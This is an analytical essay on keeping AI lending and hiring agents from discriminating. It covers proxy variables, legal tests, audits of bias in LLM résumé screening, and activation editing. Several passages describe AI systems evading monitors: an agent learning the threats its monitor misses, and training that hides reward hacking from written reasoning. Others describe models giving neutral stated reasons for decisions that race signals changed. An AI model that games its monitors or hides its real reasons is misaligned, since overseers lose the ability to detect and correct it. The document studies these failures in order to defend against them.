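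Suppose a threat can take 1,000 forms and the bank's monitor catches 990 of them. If debt collectors chose their wording at random, the monitor would catch 99 percent of threats. But if training penalises the agent whenever the monitor catches it, and threats still bring in more money than reminders, the agent will learn to use the other ten. The monitor will then catch none of the threats that borrowers receive, even though its error rate on the original 1,000 forms hasn't changed.

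The sceptics can overstate this contrast, because people look for gaps in the law too, as Duke Power may have done with its aptitude tests. Judges sometimes choose procedures with this in mind. In *Mobley*, Workday wanted the plaintiffs' burden of proof at the first stage to rise with the amount of evidence the parties had already exchanged. Judge Lin refused, partly because a party could then withhold important evidence, or negotiate a longer exchange, to make the other side's task harder.

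The law's real advantage may be that courts can respond to a new way of evading a rule with a new judgement, but courts are slow. *Mobley* will have been going on for four years when Lin hears the motions in March, and a lending agent could make millions of decisions in that time.

A designer can copy the court to some extent by keeping a test out of training and using it only on the finished agent. This works best once. If the bank retrains a bad agent every time it fails, and each new version has a 10 percent chance of slipping through, the chance that at least one of twenty versions passes is

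1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

Xiang and Raji draw a related lesson from procedural justice, which concerns fair processes in law. They want people to examine the institutions around an algorithm as well as its inputs, including whether anyone can contest its decisions. For the bank, that would mean having someone with the authority to reverse a refusal, and keeping a record of complaints that is never used as a score in training.

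The problem is clearest for outcome rules, since an agent rewarded for a low measured gap or low measured distress can gain by distorting the measurement. But it also affects a ban on reasons or means if the designer enforces the ban by penalising detected violations, as happened with the nationality monitor in the MONA experiment. A path-specific objective is harder to game, because if the agent gets no reward for what it achieves through fear, training does not push it towards the ten threats that the monitor misses.

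## Whether proxies defeat a ban on reasons

A bank can keep race out of its lending agent's data and still approve two racial groups at very different rates. Suppose four fifths of group A and one fifth of group B live in postcode 1, and everyone else lives in postcode 2. The agent approves 90 percent of applicants from postcode 1 and 40 percent from postcode 2, whatever their race. The approval rates are then

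group A: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80

group B: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.50.

Group B's rate is 0.625 times group A's, well below four fifths. Yet the agent never uses race, and it treats neighbours from different groups alike.

Whether a ban on racial reasons should also cover the postcode, as a proxy for race, depends on what "proxy" means, and people define it differently. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz 2022) compares the definitions in use and concludes that none of them is clearly the right one. Under some of them, a ban on proxies would rule out almost every useful variable, while under others this bank could carry on as before.

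### What makes a variable a proxy

On the broadest definition, a proxy is any variable that correlates with the trait. Tschantz points out that a genetic test for the sickle-cell gene would then be a proxy for race, even when a doctor uses it to predict sickle-cell anaemia. Correlations also depend on the population. A variable might be unrelated to race in the world as a whole, closely related to it in the United States, unrelated in Georgia and closely related in Atlanta. Nearly everything correlates with race at least a little, so a ban on every correlated variable would leave the agent with almost no information to use. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) also requires the variable to influence the decision, but that excludes only data the agent ignores.

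An older meaning depends on motive. In the mid-twentieth century, many American banks and insurers refused to serve certain neighbourhoods because Black people lived there, a practice known as redlining.

In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, Prince and Schwarcz (2020) say that a firm discriminates by proxy, even without a bad motive, when a neutral practice is useful to it at least partly because the practice picks out people with a protected trait. They imagine a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to genetic tests for cancer risk. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to have a family history of these cancers, so it is a proxy for genetic risk. It is probably not a proxy for race, even though the higher price falls mainly on Black customers. An analyst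 can test this by adding the trait itself to the model. Membership should stop predicting claims once the model includes genetic risk, but it would still predict them if the model included race instead.

The postcode can pass or fail this test with exactly the same approval rates. Suppose the two groups are the same size and the bank's records show that 8 percent of borrowers in postcode 1 default, against 20 percent in postcode 2. Here are two ways in which that could come about:

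| Why the postcode predicts default | A, postcode 1 | B, postcode 1 | A, postcode 2 | B, postcode 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through income | 8% | 8% | 20% | 20% |
| Only through race | 4% | 24% | 4% | 24% |

In the first row, people in postcode 2 earn less, and neighbours default equally often whatever their race. In the second row, address makes no difference by itself, but local employers lay off members of group B first, so they default more often wherever they live. Four fifths of the people in postcode 1 belong to group A, so the default rate there is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 24 = 8 percent, and the same calculation for postcode 2 gives 20 percent. A bank with no data on race sees rates of 8 and 20 percent in both cases, so it cannot tell the two cases apart.

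Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, define a proxy as a variable that the trait influences and that somebody has chosen to label a proxy. They say a decision discriminates by proxy if setting that variable to a different value would change the probabilities of the possible decisions. They like this test because it involves changing something that can be changed, such as the address on a form, rather than an applicant's race.

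| Definition | Predicts through income | Predicts only through race |
|---|---|---|
| Correlates with race | proxy | proxy |
| Correlates with race and influences the decision | proxy | proxy |
| Chosen because it tracks race | depends on the bank's motive | depends on the bank's motive |
| Useful because it reveals race | not a proxy | proxy |
| Influenced by race and labelled a proxy | proxy if labelled | proxy if labelled |

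Only Prince and Schwarcz's definition separates the two cases on the facts alone. It seems the best fit for a ban on reasons, because in the second case the agent is in effect guessing each applicant's race and acting on the guess. In the first case, the agent would have the same reason to prefer postcode 1 even if both groups lived there in equal numbers. The definition does not settle whether discrimination caused the lower incomes in postcode 2, and a lender's data could not show this.

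Kilbertus and colleagues' definition leaves the main decision to whoever does the labelling, but their analysis exposes a practical mistake. Suppose that living in postcode 2 lowers a person's credit history by 30 points, perhaps because the only lenders there charge high fees. If the bank deletes the postcode and goes on using credit history, moving someone to postcode 2 still costs her 30 points. To cancel the effect, the agent has to see the postcode and add 30 points for it. In general, if a score gives weight λ_P to the postcode and λ_X to a feature that the postcode changes by β, the postcode has no overall influence only when

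λ_P + λ_X β = 0.

Deleting the proxy is enough only if the proxy influences none of the other inputs. Race can still influence credit history by routes that don't pass through the proxy, and Kilbertus and colleagues' rule permits that.

### Cover for a trait, or inseparable from it

American courts treat a neutral criterion as disparate treatment when the decision-maker uses it as a cover for a protected trait. In *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993), a company had fired an employee whose pension was about to vest. The Supreme Court held that this was not in itself age discrimination, because years of service and age are different even though they usually rise together. The case would have been different if the company had targeted employees near their pensions because it assumed they were old.

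This rule probably permits both versions of the postcode, since nobody at the bank supposed anything about race. But the bank might later run Prince and Schwarcz's test, learn that the postcode predicts default only by revealing race, and keep using it. Prince and Schwarcz assume that discrimination can become intentional when someone knows about it and keeps using the algorithm. In *Mobley v. Workday*, however, Judge Lin held that awareness of a tool's effects is not intent. If knowledge does create liability, the bank has a reason not to run the test. Tschantz reports that the law professor James Grimmelmann and the epidemiologist Daniel Westreich raised this worry about employers and their models.

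British and EU courts have a broader rule for direct discrimination, their counterpart to disparate treatment. The leading British case is *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990). The council let people swim free at its pool once they reached the state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Peter James and his wife were both 61, but only he had to pay. The council wanted to help pensioners and had nothing against men. The House of Lords still found direct sex discrimination, because James would have swum free if he had been a woman.

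Later British judges have described this as a test of exact correspondence. Everyone the rule harms must be a man, though it need not harm every man. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) traces a similar idea through the decisions of the EU's Court of Justice, which asks whether a criterion is "inextricably linked" to the trait. Refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination. A credit score that rewards marriage directly discriminates by sexual orientation in a country where same-sex couples cannot marry. The court requires a less exact match than the British judges do. It held that a workplace ban on large, conspicuous signs of belief may directly discriminate by religion because some religions require a head covering, even though the ban would also affect someone who wore a large political badge.

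If a court finds such a link, and that the criterion significantly influenced a worse outcome, the defendant generally cannot justify the treatment. A US court would instead usually examine an unintended proxy under disparate impact, where business necessity is a defence. Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth therefore argue in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2022) that European lawyers have been too quick to treat algorithmic bias as indirect discrimination, the counterpart of disparate impact. They argue that some common algorithms may discriminate directly.

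The postcode is unlikely to be one of their successes. A fifth of the people in postcode 2 belong to group A, so the agent's preference for postcode 1 harms members of both groups. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), another lending case, the Court of Justice refused to treat a customer's country of birth as inseparable from his ethnic origin, because nobody can presume that each country has only one ethnic origin. Weerts and colleagues conclude that the courts seem to require a deterministic link, not just a statistical one.

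The British test depends on how closely a criterion matches the protected trait, while Prince and Schwarcz's definition depends on why the criterion is useful. The British test covers the swimming pool case, where the council used pension age because pensioners tend to have less money and gained nothing from pension age's link to sex. It does not cover the postcode, even when the postcode is useful only because it reveals race. Prince and Schwarcz's definition would give the opposite answer in both cases, though this comparison is an inference, since no court has considered the two together.

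Campbell and Smith (2022), in *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, propose a third basis for the British distinction. On their account, discrimination is direct when the decision-maker regards the trait as a reason to treat the person badly. The Eastleigh council would probably have won under this test. The test is also hard to apply to a trained agent, because somebody would have to establish what, if anything, the agent regards as a reason.

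The exact-match rule could still matter for AI agents, because an agent can combine variables. Weerts and colleagues describe a boys' school that began to admit girls in a certain year. A former pupil over a certain age must be male, though neither attendance nor age alone reveals a person's sex. No court has decided how elaborate such a combination may be and still fall under the rule.

A variable can also have a low overall correlation with a trait such as sex even when one of its values identifies that trait almost perfectly. In a standard dataset from the 1994 US census, Weerts and colleagues measured how much a person's place in the household reveals about sex and got 0.271 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet 2,328 of the 2,331 people listed as "wife" were women. The overall score was low because categories such as "own child" reveal very little about sex.

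### Why blocking one proxy invites another

If a regulator bans postcodes, the agent may infer race from shopping habits or phone records. Prince and Schwarcz think this is virtually inevitable when the forbidden trait predicts the outcome and no permitted data capture that link more directly. Their clearest example is the mutation that causes Huntington's disease in nearly everyone who carries it. An insurer's model without access to the genetic test result will give weight to any data that help predict it, such as visits to a support group's website, and the predictions become more accurate with more data.

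More data can also weaken proxies. Sex predicts car-insurance claims partly because young women tend to drive more carefully than young men. When insurers record sudden braking directly, a model has less use for clues about sex. A model picking tall workers might use viewing habits as a clue to sex and sex as a clue to height, but it would stop if it received the applicants' heights. So if race predicts default only because it is a rough guide to income, giving the lending agent each applicant's income should weaken the proxies for race. But if race predicts default because employers lay off one group first, and the bank has no data on layoff risk, extra data will probably strengthen them.

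Language models make it even harder to block proxies, because they read free text that is full of small clues. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested which clues remain when an employer removes names from résumés. They had a language model write a résumé for each of 100 job advertisements from Singapore, with no name or sign of ethnicity or gender. They then made 40 versions of each résumé by adding a short section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman, with five variations for each combination. One version might mention Mandarin and a robotics club, another Malay and volunteering at a mosque. The work history and qualifications stayed the same.

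Models asked to guess a candidate's ethnicity and gender were almost always right, with F1 scores (where 1 is perfect) of 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and 0.911 to 0.980 for gender. They could infer ethnicity from languages alone but needed several clues to infer gender. One model's score for gender was 0.474 with languages only, 0.774 with activities added, 0.861 with volunteering and 0.980 with hobbies as well.

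The researchers then had 18 models judge the résumés in two ways. In direct comparisons, each model chose between an altered résumé and the original. The gap in win rate between the most and least successful groups averaged 6.5 percentage points. In the other test, each model scored every résumé from 1 to 100, and the researchers calculated the share of jobs in which each group had a résumé with the top score. The gap between the highest and lowest shares averaged 6.3 points. Résumés that suggested a Chinese man did best most often, while those that suggested a Malay or Indian candidate tended to come last.

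On average, a group had a résumé at the top score for only about 30 percent of jobs, so a gap of six points is about a fifth of the average rate. If the best and worst groups were equally far from that average, their rates would be about 33 and 27 percent, a ratio of 0.81, right at the four-fifths line.

When the models had to explain each decision in two or three sentences, both gaps rose on average, to 7.2 points. Some models improved and others got worse, and the differences were not statistically significant, so the safest conclusion is that requiring an explanation does not reduce the gaps.

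The study measures how vulnerable the models are, not how much discrimination occurs in real hiring. Tan and colleagues used deliberately stereotyped clues, and an employer might reasonably value a robotics club. Such preferences can't explain all the results, because the Chinese version also won most often in all four models they tested with résumés that differed only in language, and none of the jobs required a particular language. The results also don't prove that the models inferred a candidate's ethnicity and acted on it, since the models may have favoured the words themselves.

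Prince and Schwarcz's account does not fully explain this result. They expect a model to find proxies because the trait helps it predict something. Here the researchers made the candidates equally qualified, so ethnicity predicted nothing, and an ideal judge would have had no response incentive on ethnicity. A bank that removed every incentive to use race would still need to check what its agent had learned.

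### Correlated routes to a forbidden end

The same problem arises when a rule bans a means. In the earlier example, a path-specific objective counted $190 from a threat of arrest but excluded the $70 gained through fear, so the agent sent a reminder, which brought in $200.

Now suppose that the bank also records how often each borrower opens the letter, and does not declare this delicate. Frightened borrowers open it again and again, so in the bank's data fear and reopening always rise together. A model trained on these data cannot tell which of them leads to payment. If it attributes a share s of the $70 to reopening, the threat scores

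190 + 70s,

which beats the reminder as soon as s is more than one seventh. Tschantz notes that ridge regression, a common statistical method that discourages large weights, divides the weight equally between two identical predictors. The threat would then score $225. The bank has held fear fixed exactly as the method requires, and the agent sends the threat anyway.

Armstrong and Gorman's mobile game, in which a player's skill stood in for a ranking of weapons, fails for the same reason. But the bank can remedy the problem with an experiment, which it can't do for race because nobody can reassign an applicant's race. It could send some borrowers a friendly notification that prompts them to reopen the letter without frightening them. If they don't pay more often, the model learns that reopening was never the cause.

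An experiment does not help if the permitted route itself changes the forbidden variable. For example, bold red type might bring in money fairly by getting letters noticed, but also frighten borrowers. If each step on a boldness scale from 0 to 10 adds $2 in payments because more borrowers notice the letter, and nothing because of fear, an agent that gets no credit for fear will still choose 10. An agent choosing at random would average 5. Although fear is only a side effect, training pushes it to its maximum because fear rises with something the agent is rewarded for.

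This weakens the hope that an agent with no motive to change a delicate state will do it little harm. Farquhar and colleagues base that hope on the state's stability, but a state that survives random disturbance may not survive steady pressure in one direction.

### An outcome test behind the ban

A ban that only withholds race therefore fails whenever other data reveal it. Forbidding everything that correlates with race would end most lending, and a list of forbidden proxies would leave the agent free to find others. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* suggests that lawmakers could instead cap an algorithm's "proxy power". But if a cap limits how accurately the inputs reveal race, it treats both versions of the postcode alike. In each version, guessing that everyone from postcode 1 belongs to group A and everyone from postcode 2 to group B would be right for four applicants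 out of five.

A ban on using what the postcode reveals about race is more precise, and an auditor with the right data can enforce it by training a second model that receives race as well as postcode. If the postcode keeps its weight, it was useful for some other reason. If the weight shifts to race, the postcode was standing in for it. This works well when one of the two is clearly the better predictor. When they are nearly interchangeable, ridge regression will again divide the weight between them, making the result hard to interpret.

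The economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed a repair based on the same idea in 2011, and Prince and Schwarcz include it among their possible remedies. The bank trains its model with race included, then gives every applicant the same average value for race when it makes predictions. If the postcode predicts default only through race, the model learns rates of 4 percent for group A and 24 percent for group B and gives the postcode no weight. Everyone's predicted rate is then 14 percent, and the gap in approvals disappears. If the postcode predicts default through income, the model gives race no weight, the predictions stay at 8 and 20 percent, and the gap remains.

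This repair should be less likely to reward irrelevant clues than a penalty on the gap, which taught an agent to favour users of a particular shop. But the bank has to use race in training, which may carry the legal risks that follow from *Ricci*. A language model that reads applications as text also has no single race input to replace with an average, although a designer might try to edit the model's internal representation of race.

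None of this happens unless someone first suspects a problem, and the lending agent's inputs give no sign of one. The obvious warning is the gap between approval rates of 80 and 50 percent. So a ban on reasons does seem to need an outcome test, at least to prompt an investigation. The test can't settle the case, because the gap is the same whether the postcode is a proxy for income or for race. A bank could respond to the gap by running the second model, and a regulator could make liability depend on the result.

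That is narrower than disparate impact, under which the bank might have to justify the gap even when it comes entirely from income. But it could be stricter about proxies. Prince and Schwarcz think current disparate impact law catches few of them, because a firm can usually show that an accurate predictor serves a business need. Under a ban with an alarm, the bank could not defend using the postcode on the grounds that it is accurate if that accuracy came from race.

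For the letters, the bank could survey a sample of borrowers after each update to the agent and keep the answers out of the agent's training. If borrowers report more fear, someone would look for the cause, whether it is reopened letters or red type. Such an alarm is easier to design than a penalty because it only has to detect a change, not determine how heavily to weigh it. It may therefore be usable even for a recommender that alters people's politics, although a person would still have to judge whether the system had informed the users or steered them.

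## Whether a forbidden reason can be found inside a model

When a gap in approvals triggers the bank's alarm, an auditor has to find out whether race affected the lending agent's decisions. A ban on deciding for certain reasons can be enforced only as well as auditors can detect those reasons. An auditor can run the agent again with one fact changed, read the reasoning it writes, and examine the numbers it computes while deciding. Researchers have tried all three methods, mostly on language models that screen job applicants, because economists had already spent decades testing employers for discrimination by sending them matched résumés.

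### Changing only the name

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 language models on about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States. For each advertisement, they invented four pairs of candidates. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The researchers gave each model one candidate at a time and asked for a "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.

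GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023, accepted only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. The gap in acceptance rates was therefore

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points.

The field experiment on which the researchers based their study covered 108 large companies and found a gap of 1.6 points among human employers. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four showed no clear gap. Results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, but ten of the 12 later models with complete data favoured women.

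GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model from 2023 in the set, so the audit provides little evidence about that generation as a whole. It better supports the conclusion that an auditor can't assume the direction of a bias.

Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, favoured Black names by a net 3.0 points, but it treated the two candidates differently in 3,643 pairs, or 15 percent. About 2,180 of those decisions favoured the Black candidate and 1,460 the white one. Under the but-for test in *Bostock*, the name appears to have changed the result in each of these pairs. But some borderline candidates might also have lost their interview if the researchers had swapped one white name for another. This kind of audit therefore measures the average effect of race quite well, but it is much weaker evidence that race decided any particular application.

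### How training changes the weight of a trait

Developers first train a language model to predict large amounts of text, then train it further to follow instructions and human norms, which many people call alignment. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) studied 29 models and compared ten of them before and after alignment. They used candidate profiles that explicitly stated race, gender and disability, across 177 occupations.

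The models that had been through both stages chose women 13 percent more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8 percent more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6 percent less often than others. Human employers in earlier experiments gave Black candidates 32 percent fewer positive responses and disabled candidates 41 percent fewer. In the ten matched comparisons, alignment training made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large and the disability penalty about two and a half times as large.

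Part of that growth came from the models responding more strongly to profiles in general. Before the second stage, they hardly responded to anything in a profile, including skills and education. The same training multiplied the weight of every qualification by between 3.4 and 4.5. The effects of race and gender therefore grew only slightly more than those of qualifications, and the effect of disability grew less. This comparison is an inference from the study's figures. Under a ban on reasons, the absolute effect is still what counts, because giving weight to other factors does not excuse using a forbidden one.

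Wang and colleagues looked for the source of the difference in Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers published all of the training data. Disability comes up in 4.6 percent of the safety examples, compared with 5.1 percent for race and 5.8 percent for gender. But examples that argue for equal standing are 40 percent rarer for disability than for race. This gap is a plausible cause, but so far it is a correlation in one family of models.

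### Why matched audits disagree

A November 2026 study, *Before a Human Reads the Name*, seems to contradict the finding that models favour women. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. They asked five models to estimate a salary for each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. The male versions got a higher average estimate than the female versions in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98 to 2.82 percent.

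The two findings can both be true because the models were answering different questions. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) separately asked a set of older models three questions about the same résumés. Overall, the models were 14 percent more likely to hire women than otherwise identical men, and they generally rated women as better qualified, yet most of them proposed lower pay for women. The overall pay gap was under three cents on the dollar. Because the questions were separate, the models were not offering women lower pay in exchange for a better chance of being hired. A bank that audited only its agent's loan approvals could similarly miss a disparity in the interest rates the agent set.

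The studies also disagree about what counts as the same applicant. Keita and colleagues changed more than the name. In one example the woman was an "understanding" professional and a "people manager", and the man was "technical" and a "technical lead". In a follow-up with 300 résumés and four of the models, they swapped these descriptions while keeping the line with the name, title and pronouns, and then did the reverse. For DeepSeek in the ordinary recruiter's role, the two effects were

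1.47% from the name line + 1.03% from the descriptions = 2.50%.

For GPT-4o-mini, the name line had no significant effect, so only the descriptions clearly raised the man's estimate. A male name line raised estimates in three of the four models for the ordinary recruiter and in one for the senior expert.

An employer would say that paying more for a technical lead is not sex discrimination. The strength of that defense depends on whether the words report different work or just describe the same work in the way people tend to describe men. The second reading fits the experiment better because every version had the same work history, but real résumés would include both cases. The auditor has to choose what to hold fixed, as Justices Gorsuch and Alito did.

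The average gap between groups can also be zero when race affects every candidate's score. Suppose a model adds three points for Black candidates with work experience and deducts three from Black candidates without it. If half the test résumés show experience, the average gap is zero. Studies have found similar patterns. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.0 Flash score 172,800 combinations of freelancers and projects. Gender and ethnicity carried little weight on average, but the model weighted skills and reputation differently for different groups. Wang and colleagues found that alignment training increased the reward for general skills among women, Black candidates and disabled candidates, but also added an extra penalty for all three groups when a profile showed no work experience. An auditor who tested only strong résumés would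 miss that penalty.

Names are also only one signal. Keita and colleagues cite earlier work in which models suggested less prestigious jobs to people who wrote in African American English. They also describe the study of 361,000 résumés that Kim and Eisler cite, in which a GPT model gave women higher scores and Black men lower ones. So a test that finds no effect of names shows only that the model did not respond to those names, when asked that question, on applications like the ones in the test.

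### From answers to actions

The lending agent does more than score a form, and the extra steps might increase its discrimination. For example, it could ask one group for more documents, or find reasons for doubt during a long deliberation. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four models and 7,909 decisions about invented job applicants, loan applicants and patients, whose names suggested white, Black or Hispanic men and women. The models decided immediately, after reasoning, after staging a debate between an advocate and a sceptic, or with the option of asking for more information.

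An early draft of the study reported a substantial disparity that turned out to be almost entirely a statistical mistake. The researchers had taken the difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring of the six groups and divided it by the difference between two runs on identical input, which measures the model's own randomness. The ratio was about 2.4. But six random readings naturally spread further apart than two. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the expected spreads are 2.53σ and 1.13σ, so the ratio with no discrimination at all is

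2.53 / 1.13 ≈ 2.25 (from unrounded values).

A bank that compares six groups of borrowers could easily make the same mistake. It can avoid this by comparing the six groups with six readings of pure noise.

After the correction, the researchers tested whether the groups came out in a consistent order. They shuffled the group labels within each profile and checked how often chance produced an equally strong pattern. Four of 34 combinations of model, task and condition passed this test, all of them in hiring. White men's names scored lowest in all four, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. The lending and medical decisions showed no reliable difference.

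Differences of that size can matter near a cut-off. In one of the four cases, Anthropic's Sonnet advanced 50 percent of the candidates with white men's names and 64.6 percent of those with Black women's names, a ratio of 0.77, just under the four-fifths threshold. The test used only 24 invented profiles, so this result is only a reason to test again, and Morla and colleagues treat it that way.

The disparity did not grow steadily as the instructions called for more deliberation, but the test was too small to rule out such growth. The models also did not reliably ask for more information about one group than another. The test included no real actions. Each decision was a single call to the model, and a model that asked for more information never received any. The test therefore leaves open whether bias in actions differs from bias in answers. Morla and colleagues cite a simulation of credit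 scoring in which several agents together produced a bias that no single agent accounted for, which is a reason to test whole systems.

### What a model is told and what it writes

The easiest way to enforce a ban is to put it in the agent's instructions. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tried four written warnings against discrimination in a simple hiring test. As in earlier studies, the warnings reduced racial gaps to near zero. They then kept the warnings but added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the gap for the open model Mistral Small rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Wherever a bias appeared, it favoured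 Black candidates and women.

The effect was hard to predict. The gap disappeared when the three commercial models had to reason before answering, but it returned when the instructions said to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Deleting the phrases in Meta's description about welcoming people of all backgrounds barely changed the gap, although they had seemed an obvious cause. A bank that tested its agent with a short prompt and then deployed it with a long one would have learned little about the deployed agent.

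Karvonen and Marks also searched Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning on 63 résumés for any mention of race or gender and found none. The model had changed its decision on each of these résumés when only the signal of race or gender changed. It gave neutral reasons for each decision, which would have satisfied a reader who saw only one version of the résumé.

An employment lawyer would recognise the pattern as pretext, but that word suggests that someone knows the real reason and conceals it, which the experiment doesn't show. Keita and colleagues say that their own models' explanations are text the models were asked to write, not a record of how they reached their answers, and the same applies here. The distinction hardly matters for detection, because the matched résumé proved that the signal had changed the decision and the written reasons gave no hint of it. An agent's written reasoning can be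 strong evidence against it if it mentions race, but is very weak evidence in its favour if it doesn't. Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning may be more reliable on hard problems, where a model needs the steps to reach the answer, but screening a résumé doesn't require such steps.

Penalising an agent during training whenever its reasoning refers to race may teach it to use race without mentioning it. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the model of that name, describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Reward hacking means scoring well through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. According to the figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng 2026), terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning,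 while features of the solutions that go with hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 percent, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about constant, so the penalty probably caused the change.

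A reward hack is a forbidden means rather than a forbidden reason, but the lesson very likely applies to both. The agent in the MONA experiment learned to slant its summaries without naming anyone's nationality, because a monitor penalised the word. A bank that wants to use its agent's reasoning as evidence should leave that reasoning out of the agent's training score, even when the bank dislikes what it contains.

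### Editing what a model represents

Since neither instructions nor explanations are reliable, Karvonen and Marks went inside the models. As a language model reads, each of its layers turns every word or part of a word into a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers have found that many concepts correspond to a direction in the space of these numbers, so that moving along it means, for instance, "more likely to be a woman". The method has four steps, which the researchers apply at every layer:

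1. Run the model on texts that differ in the race of the person they describe, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other, and rescale the result to get a direction u of length 1.
3. Find the point b halfway between the two groups along that direction.
4. When the model reads a real résumé, move every activation v to the halfway point:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

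v·u measures how far v lies along the direction u. If the two groups average 2 and 4, then b is 3. An activation at 4.2 moves back by 1.2 and one at 1.9 moves forward by 1.1, so both end up at 3. The part of v at right angles to u doesn't change. The researchers did the same for gender.

In the realistic tests on four open models, the edit brought every gap below 2.5 percentage points, and usually below 1. It lowered scores on a standard test of general knowledge by at most half a point for two of the models, and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the two versions of Gemma 3. A cruder edit, which moved activations to zero instead of the halfway point, left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

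The researchers also tested a proxy for race. They replaced the names on résumés with membership of an alumni network, either at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or at Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse. That preference alone doesn't show whether the models were responding to race or to something else about the colleges. But the edit that erased the direction for race, which the researchers had built from a separate set of invented texts, removed most of the gap. If the models had preferred Morehouse for its teaching, for example, the edit should have made little difference.

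This comes close to Prince and Schwarcz's test of whether a variable is useful because it reveals the trait, and it works on free text, which has no race column to add to a model. It isn't conclusive, because the direction may also reflect other differences between the two sets of texts, such as social class.

The edit also has an important blind spot. A bank that trained its agent on repayment records might end up with a model that connects the postcode straight to default, without representing race anywhere on the way. Erasing the direction for race would then leave the proxy in place, even if the postcode predicted default only because of race. The method is better suited to associations that a language model has absorbed from text than to patterns it has learned from a lender's own data. (No source tests this case.)

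Other work on editing has been less successful. Karvonen and Marks report that in 2025 Nguyen and Tan used a different method to remove about half of the racial bias from two small models, and that the edit worked poorly when they reworded the prompt. This is partly why Karvonen and Marks drew their directions from one kind of text and tested them on another. Their tests covered only Black and white candidates and two genders, and left out detailed job descriptions. Their method also required access to the models' activations, so they could not edit the three commercial models.

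Other internal evidence also suggests that these representations affect decisions. Wang and colleagues measured how much each trait contributed to the hiring decision at every layer of an Olmo 3 model, before and after alignment training. At the last layer, training raised the contribution of being Black by 0.44 and of being a woman by 0.27, but lowered that of being disabled by 0.08. The models' choices changed in the same directions.

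Editing may also be easier to defend legally than a training penalty on the gap in approvals, though no court has considered the technique. The designer uses race labels to find the direction, but never learns any applicant's race and doesn't aim at equal outcomes. The edit is meant to leave in place any gap that results from income.

### What records alone can show

A regulator may have none of this access, only a file of past decisions and how they turned out. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* proves how little one can infer from such a file about an agent's view of race. The theorems assume that the agent uses a causal model of the world to choose whatever it expects to turn out best, and that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions match what happened in the setting where the observer watched it. They also assume that the observer can see the outcome the agent is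 trying to achieve. These assumptions help the observer, who would usually know less.

For the lending agent, let the outcome be 1 if a borrower repays and 0 if not. Suppose that 60 percent of borrowers like a particular applicant from group B repaid. The counterfactual fairness gap is the probability, according to the agent's model, that she would have repaid if she had belonged to group A, minus 0.6. Her income and address are allowed to change along with her race. Theorem 5 shows that the gap can lie anywhere from −0.6 to 0.4. The agent's model could imply that she would certainly have repaid as a member of group A, that she certainly would not have, or anything in between, and the agent would behave in exactly the same way.

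Behaviour does narrow down the direct gap, in which race changes and the other recorded facts stay fixed. Let P_A and P_B be the shares of all borrowers who belong to each group and match a certain description, such as a given income and postcode, and let R_A and R_B be the shares of those people who repay. The agent's expected repayment for group B minus that for group A then lies between

R_B P_B + (1 − R_A) P_A − 1 and 1 − (1 − R_B) P_B − R_A P_A.

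If each group's matching members make up 20 percent of borrowers, and 90 percent of those in group A and 60 percent of those in group B repay, the limits are −0.86 and 0.74, compared with −1 and 1 without any data. The limits are so wide because the other 60 percent of borrowers may differ in ways the file doesn't record, so we can't tell from the file how they would repay if they had this income and postcode. Assuming that no such hidden differences matter gives a single answer, 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3.

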